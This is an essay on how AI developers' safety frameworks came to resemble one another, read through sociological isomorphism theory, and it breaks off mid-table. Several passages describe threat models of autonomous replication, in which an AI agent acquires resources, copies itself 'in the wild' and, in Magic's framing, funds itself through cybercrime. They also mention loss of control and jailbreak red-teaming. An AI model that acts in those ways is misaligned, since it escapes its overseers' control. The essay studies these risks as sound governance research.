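# How shared evaluators, advisers and staff spread AI safety framework templates among developers

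## What AI safety frameworks contain and who helps to write them

An AI safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks under other names, and by 2025 twelve companies had written one. Most of these documents deal with rare and very large harms, such as those from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that can attack critical infrastructure or automate AI research.

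*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI safety frameworks change between versions, identifies their operative parts: capability thresholds, a commitment to test whether a model has crossed one, and a stated consequence if it has. Much of the rest of a framework, such as who signs off, how often the tests run and how the company may revise the text, supports that conditional rule.

### One rule, from threshold to halt

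Most other developers have some version of Anthropic's rule on biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic set the line at a model able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. It gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. Such a line is called a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. The clause appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a side-by-side collection of excerpts compiled by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

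The threshold measures uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting harm, compared with the tools they already had. A model can recite a great deal of microbiology and still provide very little uplift, because a library would have provided the same information. Uplift therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. For a separate threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers as a baseline a world with only the best models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past matters because, if each new model were compared only with the last, many small improvements could add up to something very dangerous without any single model crossing the threshold.

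Testers cannot run the real experiment, so they use stand-ins. METR reports that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. Anthropic also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, many frameworks also commit developers to drawing out a model's full abilities before trusting the result.

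Test results are seldom conclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Adding safeguards because of that uncertainty is more cautious than the written threshold requires, since the threshold is based on what a model can do.

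Safeguards are measures against theft or misuse of a model, and they have to cover both. Someone may misuse the model by asking it for help through the ordinary product, or may steal its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A thief with the weights can run the model on other machines with the company's filters removed, so filters on outputs offer little protection unless the weights are also secure. Anthropic called its graded packages of protections AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, is its response to the biological threshold. According to Anthropic, ASL-3 includes classifiers that guard against dangerous use, exemptions from those classifiers for trusted users, security controls, and a continuing search for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) through red-teaming and bug bounties.

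Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This commitment goes back to the policy's first version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In that version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Under this original rule, Anthropic would neither release nor continue training a model that could significantly help a novice towards such a weapon unless ASL-3 protections were in place.

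Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that last step in February 2026, with version 3.0. Version 3.4 keeps the biological threshold almost word for word but no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons in it, and Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections or better ones. But it now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not bind itself to the industry recommendations. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic keeps a narrower halt that applies when it has a highly capable model, clearly leads, and has no strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

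This changes fairly little for the biological rule today, since the protections already exist. It matters more for higher thresholds, such as the full automation of AI research, where Anthropic recommends security against the strongest attackers and says it cannot guarantee the safety level of such systems by itself.

OpenAI's rule has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

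In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability, the upper level in its framework, in its unreleased model Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new monitoring and security measures that would guide how fast the company developed its models. On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had done so for any model. It found that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, as its framework requires for a Critical model; the framework does not prohibit release at that level.

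### Publication and current versions

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta", on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. That month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a coding start-up, published theirs that summer.

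According to the dates in Zhu's corpus, seven companies published their first frameworks between 3 and 17 February 2025: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (in draft), Cohere and NVIDIA. The AI summit in Paris, held the same month, could explain the timing, but it hardly explains what the companies chose to write.

Safety frameworks have since become a regulatory requirement for some developers. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain one, and a California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Some companies have responded by writing a second document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May to describe how its practices align with both sets of rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic has had a separate Frontier Compliance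 Framework since December 2025.

The table gives each developer's first framework and the latest version that Zhu collected. The newest framework in that corpus dates from July 2026.

| Developer | First framework | Latest version collected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
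| Naver | June 2024 | AI Safety Framework 2.0, July 2026 |
| Magic | July 2024 | AGI Readiness Policy 1.0, July 2024 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |
| G42 | February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, February 2025 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 |
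| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, February 2025 |

OpenAI's entry is the oldest among the three pioneers, and the company has been working on a replacement. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the Astra findings had prompted a rewrite. Meta's first framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Its renamed revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control, which several of Meta's rivals already tracked. Meta also softened the measure for a High rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations," according to its change log, which Zhu quotes.

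A framework's first version is better evidence of borrowing than later ones, because developers keep revising the texts and mostly weaken them. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across twelve revisions and found that 230 of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. Two frameworks that resemble each other in 2026 may do so because their developers loosened them in parallel.

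### Who is in the room

Each company decides what its own framework contains, but its staff do not work alone. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), an essay on who bears responsibility for a model's failures, stresses that people set the thresholds in these frameworks. It gives the example of Meta, which identifies new catastrophic outcomes in workshops that include outside specialists. Some outsiders work with several developers and can bring a template with them, meaning a reusable set of headings, terms, definitions or sample clauses from which a company can write a framework. A carrier is a person or organisation that passes on part of a template in this way, and there are five kinds to consider.

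Advisers help companies draft their frameworks. METR, which introduced the concept of these policies in 2023, has written two example frameworks and, in *Published company policies*, invites developers that are exploring a policy to get in touch. Third-party evaluators test companies' models or review their risk assessments, and one evaluator may do this for several competitors. Government safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced AI and advise on its risks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association where safety staff from competing developers can meet. Staff who move from one developer to another, or between developers, evaluators and governments, take with them what they know about writing a framework.

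This kind of contact can be hard to see in the published texts. In August 2025 xAI listed "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government safety institute, among the organisations it had worked with to identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu found that a replacement file, dated two days later but with the same version label, omitted the name.

The frameworks differ. Cohere's is largely about malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR cautions that each policy reflects its own approach. But they also have specific similarities. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers and researchers, both define a biological risk threshold in terms of a person with a "basic" technical background. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins with the core components of "such Frameworks", as if they were an established type of document.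 These similarities could come from legal pressure, imitation of a rival's published text, several competent teams reaching the same answer, or the people the companies share.

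## Normative isomorphism: how professional networks make organisations alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same line of work so often end up alike. They gave three answers that researchers still use. Someone with power over the organisations may push them to become alike, the organisations may copy one another, or their professional staff may bring the same ideas to all of them.

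Until then, the usual explanation for why organisations become alike was efficiency. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in their research review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, describe two versions of it. In one, organisations in the same environment each look for the form that suits it best and find roughly the same one. In the other, competition removes the organisations that fit badly, leaving similar survivors. DiMaggio and Powell thought that by the late twentieth century the state and the professions were doing more than the market to make organisations alike. They also noted the paradox that "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them."

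Isomorphism means sameness of form. It happens within what the two sociologists called a field, which is all the organisations in a recognised area of activity, including producers, suppliers, customers and regulators. A field can settle on more than one standard type. DiMaggio had studied performance venues in nineteenth-century New England, which once offered both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare. They later separated into popular and elite houses, and the venues within each type came to resemble one another.

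### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

Coercive isomorphism comes from organisations that others depend on, most often the state. It can happen without an order. Boxenbaum and Jonsson give the example of a firm that must obtain a quality certificate before a customer will accept it as a supplier. Mimetic isomorphism comes from uncertainty, when managers who cannot tell what works copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. Normative isomorphism comes from shared professional ideas about the proper way to do a job. An accountant who moves to a new employer keeps the books much as before, because accountants share a view of how it should be done.

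*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells how DiMaggio and Powell saw all three pressures at once at WNET, New York's public television station. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding on which WNET relied, and the station could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. Uncertainty also gave it reason to imitate other broadcasters, and employees in its industry moved between companies. Consultants then advised WNET to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster. It would be very hard to say how much each pressure contributed to the reorganisation.

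Forty years later, Powell reduced the theory to 75 words for a lecture. His summary, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), starts with competition, which is enough to make organisations alike where it is fierce and strongly rewards performance. Where it is not, organisations in a well-structured field will still become alike under any one of three conditions: common regulation, success that is hard to define or predict, or an active profession.

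AI developers compete fiercely, but probably not over the content of their safety frameworks. Customers are unlikely to choose a model for the wording of its biological threshold. A framework's success is also unusually hard to observe, because the disasters it is meant to prevent might never have happened anyway. So the theory gives good reason to expect imitation among developers as well as professional influence, and we can't tell from a resemblance between two frameworks alone whether imitation or professional influence produced it.

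### Schools, networks and the filtering of personnel

DiMaggio and Powell used "professionalisation" to mean the efforts of people in an occupation to control their own work by deciding which methods count as sound and who may practise, and by justifying why outsiders should defer to them. They identified two ways in which professionalisation makes organisations alike.

Professions make organisations alike through formal education and professional networks. University specialists produce a body of knowledge, students at many schools learn it, and graduates take it to many employers. Professional networks connect organisations through associations, conferences and journals, and new models spread quickly through them. Education spreads practices only as fast as classes graduate, so a new kind of practice has to rely mostly on networks. AI safety is in this position, and even its status as a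 profession is open to dispute.

Jens Beckert, in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010), describes what people learn in professional training as frames, or ideas about which goals a rule should serve and which means are likely to achieve them. Such frames can cross borders. Until 1945 cartels largely organised competition in German industry, and antitrust regulation was an American tradition with no role there. Beckert cites the introduction of antitrust regulation into Germany after the war, which Sigrid Quack and Marie-Laure Djelic studied, as an example of professional networks spreading a standard. Germany was under military occupation at the time, so professional influence alone does not explain the change.

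Selective hiring, which DiMaggio and Powell called the filtering of personnel, strengthens the effect of training. Firms hire from other firms in the same industry. They recruit their most promising staff from a handful of schools, promote executives from the same few departments, such as finance or law, and set the same skill requirements for the same jobs. This produces a pool of "almost interchangeable individuals" who hold similar posts in different organisations and tend to see problems in the same way.

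Candidates also filter themselves, without employers having to tell them to. From his office window at Yale, Powell used to watch brightly dressed students run into the bathrooms before interviews with consulting firms and come out in white shirts and navy jackets.

Filtering can make safety frameworks similar without any copying. Two safety leads who have never met may write nearly the same section because they learned the work in the same place. An outsider could distinguish this from two competent teams independently solving the same problem only by looking at the leads' careers.

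The 1983 paper turned all this into twelve hypotheses, six about a single organisation and six about a whole field. The table paraphrases them.

| Pressure | A single organisation changes more when ... | A whole field becomes more alike when ... |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | it depends heavily on another organisation, or draws its resources from few suppliers | its members rely on the same source of support, or deal a great deal with the state |
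| Mimetic | its managers do not know which means will achieve their ends, or its goals are ambiguous | few alternative models are visible, or technologies are uncertain and goals ambiguous |
| Normative | it relies on academic credentials in hiring managers and staff, or its managers take part in trade and professional associations | its workforce is more professionalised, or the field itself is more structured |

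A structured field, in the last row of the table, is one whose members interact often, know they are in a common enterprise and have a fairly settled ranking. Structure strengthens each of the pressures, so listing it beside professionalisation is a little arbitrary.

The hypotheses about hiring and associations bear most directly on shared staff and advisers. They predict that an organisation will grow more like others in its field the more it relies on academic credentials to choose managers and staff, and the more its managers take part in trade and professional associations. For AI developers, the prediction about associations is fairly easy to check in principle. A company whose safety managers regularly meet their counterparts should have a framework closer to the others than a company that stays away. The prediction about credentials is harder to apply because there is no standard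 degree in writing safety frameworks. Previous employment at a developer or an evaluator may serve as the credential instead, though that extends DiMaggio and Powell's hypothesis.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

A developer without a safety framework might download a rival's and follow its headings. If it does so because it is unsure what a framework should contain and the rival seems to know, this is a simple case of mimetic isomorphism. No one has to move between the two companies for it to happen. But copying can also be a considered choice. Beckert writes that an existing model is attractive because it spares adopters some of the work of learning by trial and error. His example is Eastern European reformers who, after state socialism collapsed, took over existing institutional templates because they had no time to develop their own. Many of these reformers had attended Western universities,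 so even here professional training may have influenced which templates looked attractive.

If the developer hires the person who wrote the rival's framework, the influence could be classed as normative or mimetic under DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 paper. They listed hiring within an industry as part of filtering, which is normative, but they also wrote, in discussing imitation, that models can spread through employees who change jobs. Later researchers have often treated such hiring as mimetic. Boxenbaum and Jonsson include the migration of executives among the channels of mimetic pressure, and cite Mary Still and David Strang's study of benchmarking at an elite bank, which chose to imitate highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives.

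The purpose of the hire seems to be the best way to tell imitation from normative influence. If the managers hired the author to get what the rival has, they are imitating the rival. If they wanted a competent person, and the author then wrote what any competent person in the field would write, the mechanism is normative. Companies rarely publish their reasons for hiring someone, and both reasons may apply. The new framework's text can still give some evidence, because the author can bring ideas that the old employer never published, such as a definition from an abandoned draft. Someone who had read only the published framework could not have copied those ideas.

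A consultant who works for both companies presents much the same problem. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, who planted apple trees across the American Midwest, because they spread a few organisational models throughout the country. They made the comparison while discussing imitation, and a client who asks for "what the leading company has" is imitating. But a client who asks for good practice and receives the consultant's standard outline is not imitating anyone, and may not know who else uses the outline. Its framework will resemble those of the consultant's other clients because they share an adviser with settled views, which is normative isomorphism. If this is happening, the consultant's clients should resemble one another more than they resemble equally prominent companies that used someone else.

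Coercive and normative pressure are hardest to separate when a government ministry asks every developer for a framework with certain contents and the same consultant drafted the request. The developers comply because the ministry has power over them, which is coercive pressure, but a professional chose the contents. A researcher's findings would depend on who was interviewed, since the companies would cite the ministry and the consultant would cite good practice, and both would be correct. DiMaggio and Powell allowed for this overlap. They called their typology analytic, with types that are not always distinct in practice, and noted that an outside authority may require a task and also specify which profession is to perform it.

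So in several of these cases, imitation and professional influence differ only in the company's motive, which outsiders can see least often. Contact is easier to establish. An adviser's client list, an employee's career and the dates of two drafts can show that someone could have carried a clause from one company to another, even if nobody knows why the second company accepted it.

### Takeover defences, hospitals and personnel offices

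Some of the best evidence that contact matters comes from corporate boards. In the 1980s American companies began to protect themselves against hostile takeovers with the poison pill, a plan that lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount once an unwelcome bidder's stake passes a set level. This dilutes the bidder's holding and makes the takeover far more expensive. The Lipton Archive's *The 1980s Takeover Era and Lipton's Stockholder Rights Plan* credits the invention to Martin Lipton and his colleagues at the law firm Wachtell Lipton. Anderson (2026) disputes that the pill was a single invention by one law firm and gives more weight to the Delaware Supreme Court, which approved an early version forty years ago. In Anderson's account, the court in effect let law firms write and revise the state's takeover law through private contracts.

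A board could adopt a pill without a shareholder vote, so the directors' views mattered a great deal. The sociologist Gerald Davis (1991) recorded when each Fortune 500 company adopted one during the later 1980s. He compared an economic explanation, in which managers use pills to protect themselves from shareholders, with a social one, in which companies learn from others through shared directors. Companies whose directors also sat on the boards of earlier adopters adopted sooner. Davis and Henrich Greve (1997) then compared the pill with the golden parachute, a contract that pays executives generously if they lose their jobs in a takeover. Pills spread quickly through shared directors, while parachutes spread slowly among companies located near each other. Two related practices thus spread by different routes among the same companies in the same decade, which is a good reason not to assume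 that all practices spread the same way.

Finance researchers have since used this effect to study directors' careers. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry found that adopting a pill harms a director's later career. A simple comparison could mislead, since directors who adopt pills may differ from other directors in ways that also affect their careers. The researchers therefore looked for something that makes adoption more likely but is unrelated to the director's own record. One of their measures was the number of the director's fellow board members who also served at pill-adopting companies in other industries. This measure works only if pills spread between boards through shared directors.

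Davis's finding shows that people carried the pill between companies, but not by which mechanism. A director might have told one board what another had done, and the board might then have copied it. Or the director might have come to believe that a responsible board ought to have a pill. Boxenbaum and Jonsson classify board networks as a channel of imitation. Shared lawyers are another possible explanation, because two companies with a director in common may also have used the same law firm, which would have brought its own draft. AI developers can hardly share directors, since American antitrust law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing corporations. Their nearest equivalents are shared advisers, evaluators and former colleagues.

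In hospitals, the effect of a network depended on when the hospital adopted the practice. James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) combined survey answers with archival records for more than 2,700 American hospitals to study whether each had introduced total quality management, a programme for continually improving routine processes, and what form the programme took. Many had introduced it. Early adopters adapted the programme to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to take the standard version, which brought them legitimacy (the approval of outside bodies) more than efficiency. Ties to other hospitals helped early adopters find out what they could vary, but encouraged later adopters to conform.

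This helps in interpreting the wave of frameworks published in February 2025. If developers behave like hospitals, those frameworks should be closer to a standard form than the pioneers' frameworks were to each other, even if all the developers were equally well connected. The hospital study also gives reason not to treat similar texts as evidence of similar practice. Two developers could share a paragraph on testing for uplift but run tests of very different quality. Organisational sociologists use the term decoupling for cases where an organisation adopts the expected structure, gains approval for it and carries on much as before. Boxenbaum and Jonsson add that such organisations will try to avoid close inspection, or at least to control it.

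The sociologist Frank Dobbin's research on personnel managers is the closest parallel to the case of the ministry and its consultant. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade American employers to discriminate but gave them little guidance on how to comply. Dobbin and three colleagues (1993) reconstructed the histories of 279 organisations to find out when each had introduced formal promotion procedures, such as written job descriptions and open posting of vacancies. They found that equal-opportunity law drove the spread of these procedures after 1964, whereas economists had credited efficiency and other scholars had credited employers' wish to control workers. Personnel managers devised the procedures, recommended them to each other as protection against lawsuits and watched which ones the courts would accept.

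The state put pressure on companies, and a profession provided the content of their response. Boxenbaum and Jonsson list another study by members of the same group as an example of coercive pressure. That is fair but incomplete, because nothing in the statute required a written job description. Lauren Edelman's research goes further and examines courts and regulators that judge compliance by companies' own procedures. For AI frameworks, Dobbin's work means that a legal deadline and a common adviser are not always competing explanations. A law can explain when a company wrote its framework, while a network of professionals can explain the content.

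### Objections to the theory

Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein (1999) examined how other scholars had used the 1983 paper and found that most studies concentrated on imitation and neglected coercion and professional norms. They suspected that this was partly because North American organisation theorists were more comfortable with voluntary choices than with power. They also showed that the usual measures could not support the studies' conclusions. A researcher might count how many similar firms had already adopted a practice, find that a higher count predicted further adoption, and call it imitation. But the count would rise in the same way if a regulator were pressing all of the firms to adopt the practice, or if their managers all belonged to the same association.

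Boxenbaum and Jonsson, writing eighteen years later, agree that imitation has received the most attention and report that few researchers have studied how the pressures interact. DiMaggio and Powell never claimed the types were cleanly separable, but this is only a partial defence, because anyone who claims that professionals, and not imitation, made organisations alike has to separate them somehow. A better reply is to gather evidence of how a practice spread between organisations, as Davis did with directors, instead of inferring the mechanism from the number of adopters. The same approach would work for frameworks if there were enough evidence of who worked with whom, and when.

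There is also little research on whether organisations do become alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that most studies assume they do and examine how some practice spread. The few studies that test the assumption disagree, partly because researchers measure different things. Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac found that American colleges' programmes grew less similar as higher education matured. Barbara Levitt and Clifford Nass found more uniformity in physics textbooks than in sociology ones. Rachel Ashworth and colleagues got different results from two measures of the same public organisations in the United Kingdom, which complied to a high degree with the pressures on them but converged much less on a common practice.

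That last result applies almost directly to safety frameworks. Every developer might comply with a request for capability thresholds, yet the thresholds might have little in common. A study that only checked whether each framework had a threshold would find near-uniformity, even though comparing the definitions might reveal a good deal of variety. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which elements to compare and how similar two versions must be to count as the same. Otherwise no evidence could count against the theory, because researchers can always find some dimension on which organisations resemble each other.

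Critics of the wider school make related complaints. *Speaking for Human Being* (2024), an essay that addresses these criticisms from within the tradition, lists among them that the theory is tautological, treats everything as institutional, and leaves out politics and power. The charge of tautology is fair when someone takes similarity as proof of professional pressure and then uses that pressure to explain the similarity. It is much weaker when there is evidence of contact from sources other than the similar documents. The complaint about power is harder to answer. An adviser's template may spread because the profession respects it or because the adviser has influence with a funder or a minister, and a theory that calls both of these "norms" cannot distinguish between them.

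Beckert objects that scholars have studied convergence and neglected divergence, though the same mechanisms can produce either. Scholars usually treat power as a force for sameness, as when the United States imposed democratic reforms on Germany and Japan after the Second World War. But colonial powers deliberately gave their colonies different institutions from their own, and denied political rights to the people who lived there. Established institutions can also withstand strong pressure, because they give resources to the people who benefit from keeping them. Beckert does not present this as a criticism of the 1983 paper, which set out to explain similarity and never claimed that it was the more common outcome. He asks which conditions lead to each outcome, and argues that pressure is likely to produce isomorphism when existing institutions have lost all credibility and a powerful outsider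 can enforce a replacement.

Neither condition fits AI developers very well, though a start-up with no risk procedures has none to defend and may accept an adviser's whole outline. A large company with an established compliance department is more likely to fit new thresholds into its existing forms. If so, the same adviser's influence could be obvious in the first company's framework and hard to see in the second's, and a researcher who looked only for resemblance would underestimate that influence.

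Powell has raised much the same doubt about his own work. In the 2023 lecture he imagined reviewing the 1983 paper as a new submission, and asked what happens when the mechanisms work against each other, such as when different groups of professionals clash. AI developers employ several such groups, including machine-learning researchers, security engineers, biologists and lawyers, and each has its own idea of what a risk document should look like. Cohere's framework addresses malware and discriminatory outputs, which is roughly what one would expect from people who learned about risk in business software. But Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which would explain these choices just as well.

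## Which framework elements are shared, and where they first appeared

A template can pass on a label, such as "AI Safety Level", or a list of headings, such as security, evaluation and governance, which a drafter can fill in freely. It can also pass on the wording of a threshold, such as the phrase "basic technical backgrounds", or a binding duty, such as a promise to hold a model back until its safeguards exist. A company can adopt a label without changing anything it does, whereas a duty may one day prevent a product launch. So labels and headings should spread further than duties, whoever passes them on.

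Shared details are stronger evidence of contact between companies than shared topics. Two companies with the same problem will probably both write a section on security, but they are much less likely to independently give the same example in the same parenthesis.

### METR's nine common elements

In December 2025 METR counted how many of the twelve published frameworks contained each of nine elements.

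| Element | Frameworks with it | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Policy for updates | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
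| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Amazon's lacks only a condition for halting development, while Cohere's has just four. The three elements that all twelve frameworks share are the least distinctive, since almost any corporate risk policy describes some protective measures, makes someone responsible and provides for revision. Thresholds, conditions for halting development and efforts to draw out a model's full abilities are much more specific to AI safety frameworks, and each appears in seven to nine of the twelve.

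In August 2024 METR drew the list's original eight elements from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and mentioned Magic's policy in a footnote. METR later split the conditions for halting into two, which made nine. Because the list came from those three frameworks, the counts measure how closely later frameworks resemble them. The list would probably miss any element that Naver's and NVIDIA's frameworks shared but the first three lacked.

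METR was also describing a type of document that it had helped to invent. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which came out a week after Anthropic's first policy, recommended five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. All nine elements fit into those five. Thresholds are limits, for example, and the two kinds of halt are responses. METR has therefore helped to spread these elements as well as document them, and it has advised companies on their drafts. A different outline might have made the frameworks look less uniform, but METR's counts may still be right, and anyone can check them against the excerpts printed alongside.

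International risk-management standards such as ISO 31000 offered one such outline from the start. They take an organisation through identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating its risks, and emphasise justifying the criteria by which it judges them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the frameworks with these standards. The five shared a high-level structure but differed in terminology and procedure, and they often didn't state what counted as a risk or why a threshold was set where it was. Microsoft, Google and Meta presumably employ people who know the ISO standards well, yet all three organised their documents around capability thresholds. This suggests the common structure came from within the AI field, though the source could have been a colleague, an adviser or a rival's published framework.

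Anthropic, which published the first framework, has since dropped much of the outline that other developers adopted. Its 2023 policy went through its safety levels one by one. By July 2026, its main headings were recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, with notes on the levels in an appendix.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

ARC Evals, which later became METR, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) in its first public report. The term refers to an AI agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". ARC Evals already had public partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models. The idea was in wider circulation by then. In September 2023, ARC Evals noted that several companies had promised, in commitments announced by the White House, to test their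 models for "self-replication".

Anthropic (2023) made "autonomous replication in the lab" one of its two triggers for ASL-3. A model would count as showing early signs of this ability if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks listed in an appendix. The link to ARC Evals is unusually clear because Anthropic described it in the document itself. The company wrote that it had developed the tests in consultation with ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano, thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration", and linked to its report.

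It is less clear how Magic, a coding start-up, came to use ARC Evals' term. In July 2024 it adopted the whole phrase, including the capital letters and abbreviation, but applied it, under its own definition, to a model that could keep itself running through cybercrime and spend the proceeds on unlimited copies of itself. The term had been public for at least nine months, so Magic's staff could have found it on a website or heard it from someone who used it every day. In May 2024 Google DeepMind had used ARC Evals' idea under a different name. Its "Autonomy level 1" described a model that acquires resources and runs copies of itself on rented hardware.

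Replication then became less common in the frameworks than another danger, the automation of AI research. In August 2024 METR listed both among the four main threats in the pioneers' frameworks. By December 2025 it counted research automation among the three most common threats and replication among those that only some developers evaluated. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in an online collection of AI rules, gives 15 October 2024 as the date of the version of Anthropic's policy with a threshold for autonomous research. In its March 2025 revision, Anthropic mentioned replication only in parentheses, as an example of another capability that might deserve similar attention. OpenAI used the full label in April 2025, but for one of its "research categories", dangers that it studies without setting a threshold.

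Magic and Anthropic describe the new threat in nearly the same words and, unexpectedly, the smaller company, Magic, published its version first. Magic's policy of July 2024 warned of a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". In March 2025, Anthropic set its upper research threshold at "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Magic cannot have copied the phrase from Anthropic's research thresholds, because Anthropic only introduced them in October 2024. Both companies may have used an earlier document, someone may have known an unpublished draft, or Magic may have influenced Anthropic.

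### Critical levels and critical thresholds

Google DeepMind built its May 2024 framework around "Critical Capability Levels". It identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and defined each level as the minimum set of capabilities needed to do so. In February 2025 Amazon introduced "Critical Capability Thresholds", meaning capabilities that could cause severe risks to public safety. When an Amazon model crosses one, the development team must apply safeguards.

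Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", but the word "thresholds" was already in public use. Google DeepMind had introduced its levels as a kind of capability threshold, and the companies at the Seoul summit had promised to "set out thresholds" for intolerable risks. A drafter at Amazon could have produced the term from those two documents with no outside contacts, or with help from an adviser who had worked with both companies.

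If Amazon borrowed from Google DeepMind at all, it seems to have taken mainly the label. Google DeepMind's first framework had separate biological levels for helping amateurs and for helping experts, while Amazon set a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Amazon's threshold requires "expert-level, interactive instruction", which is closer to Magic's "expert-level guidance" from seven months earlier.

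Writers can also mix up labels like these by accident. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, wrote at one point that Google DeepMind used a single "Critical Capability Threshold", which is Amazon's term, even though they had just scored both companies' frameworks in great detail. Someone drafting a framework could make the same mistake without meaning to borrow anything.

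### From low to critical

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 uses the same four words. The table shows how the two companies applied them to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, using excerpts METR collected.

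| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks or search engines | No response, or information that is already public |
| Medium | Meaningfully better help for "existing experts" with a known threat | Some help for "an existing expert" with a known threat |
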